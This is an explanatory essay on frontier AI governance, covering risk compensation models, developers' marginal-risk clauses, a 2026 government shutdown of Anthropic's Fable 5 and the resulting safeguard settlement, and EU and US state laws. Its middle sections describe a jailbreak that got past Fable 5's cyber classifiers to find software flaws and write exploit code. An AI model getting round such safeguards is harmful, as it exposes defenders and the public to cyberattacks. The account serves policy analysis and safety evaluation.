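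Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when none of these conditions is met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival while maintaining that it hadn't changed its requirements. The Astra announcement didn't cite rivals as a justification, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the group had given them some weight.

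Anthropic has become more open about this kind of reasoning and relies on it more. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI argues that keeping the strict promise alongside this clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. It therefore prefers version 3.0, in which Anthropic is open about this reasoning, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

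Under its current policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticise, but unlike OpenAI's clause, they don't oblige Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival. The fixed minimum is Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

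Companies also build different baselines into their thresholds. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice more help with a biological weapon than the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. A rival's release doesn't change either comparison. Meta's threshold, as METR quotes it, depends on how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a dangerous model from another company could keep Meta's own model below the threshold, so Meta would never have to decide which safeguards are enough.

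## Do better safeguards lead developers to take more risk?

If a rule limits only the risk that remains after safeguards, a developer can respond to better safeguards by releasing a more dangerous model. The developer then gives up part of the safety gain for more capability, and people outside the company may be no safer than before. This is called risk compensation, and much of the evidence about it comes from research on cars.

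### Peltzman's drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and stronger windscreens (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in 1975, and the conclusion he was most confident of was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

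Peltzman's explanation was that drivers have a "demand for risk". Someone who is less likely to die in a crash may drive faster to save time, which puts pedestrians in more danger. He compared trends in published death figures with economic and other variables, and concluded that extra deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited other researchers who had found that seat belts and the required vehicle designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

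Most later work found a smaller effect than Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety devices, but much less than all of it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a sizeable effect but couldn't estimate it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the tests and noted that most had found some offsetting but had used aggregate data, such as national totals, which can't show whether the people driving worse were the ones with the safer cars.

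Racing drivers seem to compensate for safety improvements more than commuters do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from driving recklessly, since it may win them a race and would save a commuter only a few minutes. AI developers are probably more like racing drivers in how much they can gain by taking risks.

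### Turning safety into capability

Suppose a developer tolerates a 0.2% chance of serious harm from each model it releases. If its safeguards stop 90% of harm, it can release a model that would carry a 2% risk without them, because a tenth of 2% is 0.2%. If it improves the safeguards to stop 95%, it can release a model that would carry a 4% risk without them. If it does, the remaining risk is still 0.2%, because the developer has used the whole improvement to release a more capable model.

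This assumes that the developer keeps its tolerance fixed, has a more dangerous model it wants to release, and measures both kinds of risk correctly. It also assumes the safeguards work as well on the new model as on the old one. Without these assumptions, the same improvement from 90% to 95% can have different results.

| Unprotected risk of the model released | Residual risk | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
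| 2% | 0.10% | None |
| 3% | 0.15% | Partial |
| 4% | 0.20% | Complete |
| 5% | 0.25% | More than complete |

A developer could end up in the last row by mistake. If it believes its safeguards stop 95% of harm when they still stop only 90%, it will release the 4% model at a residual risk of 0.4%, twice what it meant to accept. A developer is likely to make this mistake when it tests its safeguards separately and ignores the failures they share.

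A developer could also end up there deliberately. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a lab that has no fixed tolerance for risk and instead weighs the value of a more capable AI against the chance of a catastrophe. The lab chooses a level of capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. Survival is worth C + k to the lab, where k is the value it puts on life without AI, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by building nothing if S is less than k.

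If k and S are both 1, AI is too dangerous to be worth building, and everyone survives. If safety work raises S to 2, with k still at 1, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. The essay compares this to aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

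The result depends on the lab always wanting more capability. If capability beyond C = 3 were worth nothing to the lab, further safety work would only make the AI safer, and increasing S from 4 to 30 would raise the chance of survival from 47% to 90%. Compensation is therefore strongest when safety worries keep a developer well below the capability it would otherwise choose.

### Racing to the precipice

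A developer with rivals may also give up safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

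Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e·n), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if that is negative. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas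 with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a race between AI developers, more teams and more enmity between them both increase the risk. Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Information about capabilities also increases the risk, since a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has reason to cut corners.

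Better safeguards always help in this model, although Armstrong and colleagues don't put it that way. A new technique that halves the speed every team has to give up for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. With five hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, this cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The kind of compensation in the previous examples doesn't occur here because the prize is fixed, so a team can't use the new technique to build a more valuable and more dangerous AI.

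*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting corners, and the safer the race usually is. Unless luck matters so little that a small lead almost guarantees victory, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The paper's historical example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress without demonstrating it and the United States, believing it was behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

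Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. But a game is weak evidence about managers who would face the consequences of a real disaster.

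### When does safety research raise the total risk?

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several co-authors have also modelled races in which competitors can choose a more dangerous technology when it becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one such model. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company. Each company could keep its system's performance the same and gain the extra safety, or build a higher-performing system to beat its rivals. Competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit.

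Safety research still reduces risk if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where going further would be prohibitively expensive. It may therefore help most when companies are careless, because they are already near the boundary and can't become much more reckless. If they are fairly cautious, a small safety improvement may not reduce risk, but a large enough one still makes everyone safer. In the model, safety research can also increase risk overall, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

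*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes a model in which safety improvements more readily cause a net increase in risk. Two states race to deploy a technology, and each can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its strongest version before mastering the technology if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a much larger cut makes it less likely. When enmity is higher, smaller cuts are enough to make a disaster less likely, because the states would take the risk anyway.

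*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how cheaper computing, which helps with both safety and performance, affects the risk of a disaster. The effect depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If safety and performance respond equally well to extra computing, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by more than 1%, and less likely when it lowers safety by less than that. Subsidising one developer can make the race very safe if the subsidy is large enough for that developer to win easily and still pay for safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk, and so can a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

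The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fits the same pattern. In it, two firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

These models show when compensation could happen, but nobody has estimated their parameters from developers' actual decisions. Their results depend heavily on whether caution is already holding developers back. *Notes on risk compensation* said that caution wasn't holding them back much when it was written, but expected that to change. By 2026, caution had held back at least two companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Compensation is therefore a more realistic concern than it was when the paper was written.

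### What would count as evidence?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public once it had classifiers it trusted, as risk compensation predicts. But a sensible company would also do this once it had better protection, so the release alone is weak evidence of risk compensation.

Two simple assumptions about developers lead to opposite predictions. If a developer has a fixed tolerance for risk, as in the invented example, it uses the whole safety gain to increase capability. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that amount is fixed, a better safeguard provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness, and the developer doesn't offset the gain by taking more risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends reducing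 the performance lost to safe designs, which either kind of developer would want.

Outsiders would need three estimates to tell which assumption is closer to the truth: a model's risk without safeguards, the share of harm the safeguards stop, and the risk that remains. They would need these for every model a developer considered releasing, including those it held back. Compensation is roughly complete if the remaining risk stays level as safeguards improve, and partial or absent if that risk falls. Outsiders would also need to know what the developer would have released without the better safeguard, preferably from plans it wrote before the safeguard was ready.

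The most useful evidence would come from cases where a safeguard changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic, for example, found that its weapons classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. A company with a fixed tolerance for risk would be expected to restrict its models or add other protections until it fixed such a gap. After an unexpected improvement, outsiders could check whether the company loosened restrictions or removed other protections.

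The companies' publications are much too vague to show whether better safeguards lead developers to take more risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August 2026. It may have taken on enough extra risk to outweigh its better safeguards, but the summer's intrusions might instead have shown that its earlier estimate was too low. Its decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws looks more like taking extra risk because of better safeguards, but the company may have decided that the searches were less dangerous than it had thought.

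*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) suggests that if an AI agent's mistakes are easy to undo, its developer may let it guess more often instead of asking the user, leaving someone else to deal with the constant corrections. The paper proposes recording every correction against the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programmes record near-misses. These records could also show whether agents make more mistakes after developers add a better way to undo them.

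### What a risk count leaves out

Even complete compensation can leave the public better off, because people also benefit from the more capable model. Suppose serious harm would cost $1 trillion, the 2% model is worth $10 billion to the public, and the 4% model is worth $30 billion. With the better safeguards, the expected harm is $1 billion for the 2% model and $2 billion for the 4% model. Releasing the 4% model instead of the 2% model adds $20 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, so a developer that chose the 2% model to keep the whole safety gain would be making a poor choice for the public.

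That reply is right when benefits can outweigh the harm, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe that people can't recover from. A risk tolerance for each model also doesn't limit the number of models. If better safeguards let the developer release ten models in the time it would have taken to release five, and each carries an independent 0.2% risk, the total risk rises from about 1% to about 2%, even though the risk per release is unchanged.

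A stronger model may also endanger people other than those who gain from it. In Peltzman's study of car safety rules, drivers got faster journeys while pedestrians suffered more of the deaths.

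## What happened when the US government did not accept a developer's safeguards?

People outside an AI company can bear much of the risk from its models without having a say in their release. A government can act on their behalf, as the US government did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model with broad cyber classifiers, and Mythos 5, the version without those classifiers for vetted defenders. By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

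### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials.

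The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

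At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for everyone to comply with the access restriction.

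### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration the company had seen, Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government, had still not found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also still argued, as it had at launch, that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It said its layers of defence, including monitoring, made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

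Later tests supported part of this argument. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The officials' case

Officials thought the jailbreak gave access to cyber abilities that Anthropic itself had called too risky for general release. The privacy association IAPP, citing Politico, reports that Amodei's arguments left them "unmoved" because they felt Amazon's findings were proof. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

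Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Monitoring is a weak defense against this threat because banning a spy agency's account doesn't remove an exploit the agency already has.

The government had also begun to doubt Anthropic's vetting. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company,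 said there was no basis for the suspicion. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

Relations were also bad because of a dispute earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

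### What the public evidence supported

Anthropic published far more technical evidence than the government did. Officials mostly made their case through unnamed sources and posts on X, and Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Nolan reports, citing Semafor, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this suspicion with the company.

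Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had received the kind of help that defenders need every day. Anthropic had given her the report, but she had no obvious reason to defend a bad safeguard.

One weakness in Anthropic's account is that its 12 June statement mentioned the known flaws but not the code for exploiting one of them, which it disclosed on 30 June. Anthropic calls the jailbreak a borderline case, and the code was probably harmless if a much weaker model could write it. But Anthropic had meant to block exploit writing, and that block seems to have failed.

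The two sides could therefore agree about what Amazon obtained but disagree about what it meant. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, while officials could treat it as a sign that other blocks might fail too. The more often good safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, the less worrying this one was. Suppose there was a 5% chance before launch that Fable 5's safeguards were weak enough for a skilled team to find a universal jailbreak, and that if they were that weak, such a team would find a narrow one within days 95% of the time.

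| Chance that strong safeguards also have a narrow jailbreak that testers find within days | Chance that Fable 5's safeguards are weak, after the discovery |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, and neither side published a probability. The 60% case is probably closer to the truth, since security experts generally agree that people can jailbreak every current model in some way. If so, Amazon's discovery should have raised the government's concern only slightly. But an official who thought a universal jailbreak could expose banks and power grids might find even 8% too high.

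### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

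Both were new uses of the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it.

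Export law lets the government control who receives a technology, but it sets no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so the government and Anthropic had to negotiate one while the models were unavailable. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

### The settlement

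Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) includes the text of his letter. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 companies and institutions. For these users, the government accepted vetting in place of the cyber classifiers. Fable 5 had no list of vetted users, so its return depended much more on the classifiers.

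Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return for wider access, Anthropic offered the following:

- **A new classifier.** It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.
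- **Testing before release.** For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, government evaluators will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- **Research support.** Anthropic will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government tests.

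The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Those blocks affected software developers, who had no part in the negotiation.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers didn't think the original safeguards were poor, and the promises of testing and information may have mattered as much to the settlement as the classifier did.

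### A scale for the next jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version from Anthropic rates each jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (CJS stands for "cyber jailbreak severity".) Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

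- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

A jailbreak is rated CJS-0, with no further scoring, if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same result today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

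On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably have rated CJS-0 too. The scale judges a jailbreak mainly by what it adds to other tools, so it builds in Anthropic's side of the argument in June. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it shares the weakness of marginal-risk reasoning, because a rival's careless release would lower the rating.

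The draft partly addresses the officials' concern. A reviewer can raise a rating above the calculated score, for example if a jailbreak can be combined with others, but can't lower it. That would help only if the government and the developer agreed on a reviewer.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical cyber threshold in its own framework, so the government was more cautious than OpenAI's rules required.

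OpenAI agreed to stagger the release, and from 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. CAISI then did further tests, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

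The legal background was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump had signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

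An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing planned for May because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The arrangement was still unfinished when the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so officials and companies improvised in both cases.

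Whether the review was really voluntary is disputed. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that companies didn't need permission and that release decisions were entirely theirs. The official cited the order, which says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But that clause doesn't remove powers granted by other laws, and Lutnick had used export law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

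OpenAI may have had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had a strong reason to accept a request to do so, because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". After the controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government over who else could use Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported in July that only a narrow set of American organisations had access to it.

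An informal process can adapt quickly to a new danger, but companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions and warned that customers and allies would make other plans if the government could suspend access to American models without notice. Secrecy could also damage safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Companies that find jailbreaks in a partner's model may also hesitate to report them, since Amazon's report set off the shutdown.

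### Was it an equal exchange?

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control order after release | Export control order after release | Request before release |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody | Nobody until 26 June, then approved US organisations | Partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
| What came before wider access | New classifier, promises of testing and information | Approval of named partners, promise to work on release standards | More government testing and meetings |
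| General release | 1 July | None | 9 July |

In less than three weeks, the government went from insisting on an access limit for Fable 5 to accepting a stronger classifier and closer cooperation instead. It treated these measures as substitutes, but they were not necessarily equally safe. Suppose 100 harmful attempts a month would get past Fable 5's original safeguards, 20 of them through the technique that Amazon reported. Withdrawing the model would prevent all 100, while a classifier that stops 99% of attempts using that technique would prevent about 20, or fewer if attackers switch to another technique.

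Officials could still reasonably prefer the classifier, because withdrawing the model also cut off all its legitimate users. They may also have wanted time to prepare. An administration official told Axios that models at Mythos's level would have to go through the government so it could make sure its national security systems were ready. Trump had given agencies until early July to start strengthening their cyber defences, and the controls on Fable 5 ended just before that deadline, though this may be a coincidence.

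The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that the government did not always require a new classifier before allowing wider access. Axios attributes the model's wider release to more testing and meetings, so the government may mainly have wanted to learn what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. Political pressure and Anthropic's poor relations with the administration could explain some of the difference between the two cases. To find out whether the public was as safe after each restriction ended, someone would have to measure how many harmful attempts succeeded before and after, including any by approved partners.

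## How do governments' choices differ from developers'?

A government can bind every company in its territory, which a developer can't do. But it seldom has the direct control over a model that lets a developer adjust its own safeguards in detail. In June 2026, for example, the US government wanted better safeguards on Fable 5 but couldn't install them. Lutnick's letter could take the model offline, but only Anthropic could train the classifier that allowed it to return.

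### Five differences

Governments and developers share only some aims. A developer wants to avoid a catastrophe, but it also wants to sell its model and keep up with rivals. A government should care about people who never use the model but would bear most of the losses from a disaster. Its other aims, such as economic growth, military strength and, in China, control over political speech, can make it either stricter or laxer than a developer.

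Developers know more about their models because they hold the logs, test results and weights. Governments know more about some attackers, and a regulator that hears from several companies may notice a weakness they share. But a regulator learns mostly what the law makes companies tell it. California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

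Developers' and governments' tools differ most in precision. A developer can retrain a model, loosen a detector for one customer or stop a single training run. A government can demand documents, impose fines, require a licence or ban a sale, and these tools usually affect a whole model or company.

A government's rules reach further at home than a developer's, because they also bind the companies most tempted to cut corners. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. But no government's laws can reliably bind a laboratory in a rival country.

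Developers are **accountable** to their boards, investors and customers, while governments are accountable to courts and voters. Both can be secretive. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that grew out of his June order. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish annual anonymised summaries, so the public may learn less from an official report than from what the company chooses to post on its website.

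### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than any American state law does. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the developer withdraw it.

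A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages. Developers can choose a suitable mixture, but the safeguards must withstand people trying to defeat them. The Code is more prescriptive about security, where a developer that departs from the listed measures must achieve the same objectives another way. OpenAI's own framework makes much the same distinction between safeguards and security.

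The Code's most demanding commitment concerns risk acceptance. A signatory must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and develop, release or use a model only if the risks are within that level. The developer proposes the level, but unlike in a purely voluntary framework, the Commission can challenge it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

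California chose to require disclosure instead. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework or pay up to $1 million per violation.

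SB 53 legally requires companies to keep their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result a "foundational but limited regulatory regime". However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the companies' own policies. Information that people can find elsewhere doesn't count towards catastrophic risk unless the only other source is a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

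New York at first went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to fine developers up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the ban before it took effect and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

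The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 resembles California's, with some additions. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. They must also file a statement of who owns and runs the company before they operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The filing requirement resembles a licence, except that the regulator doesn't have to find the model safe. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. The new office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation.

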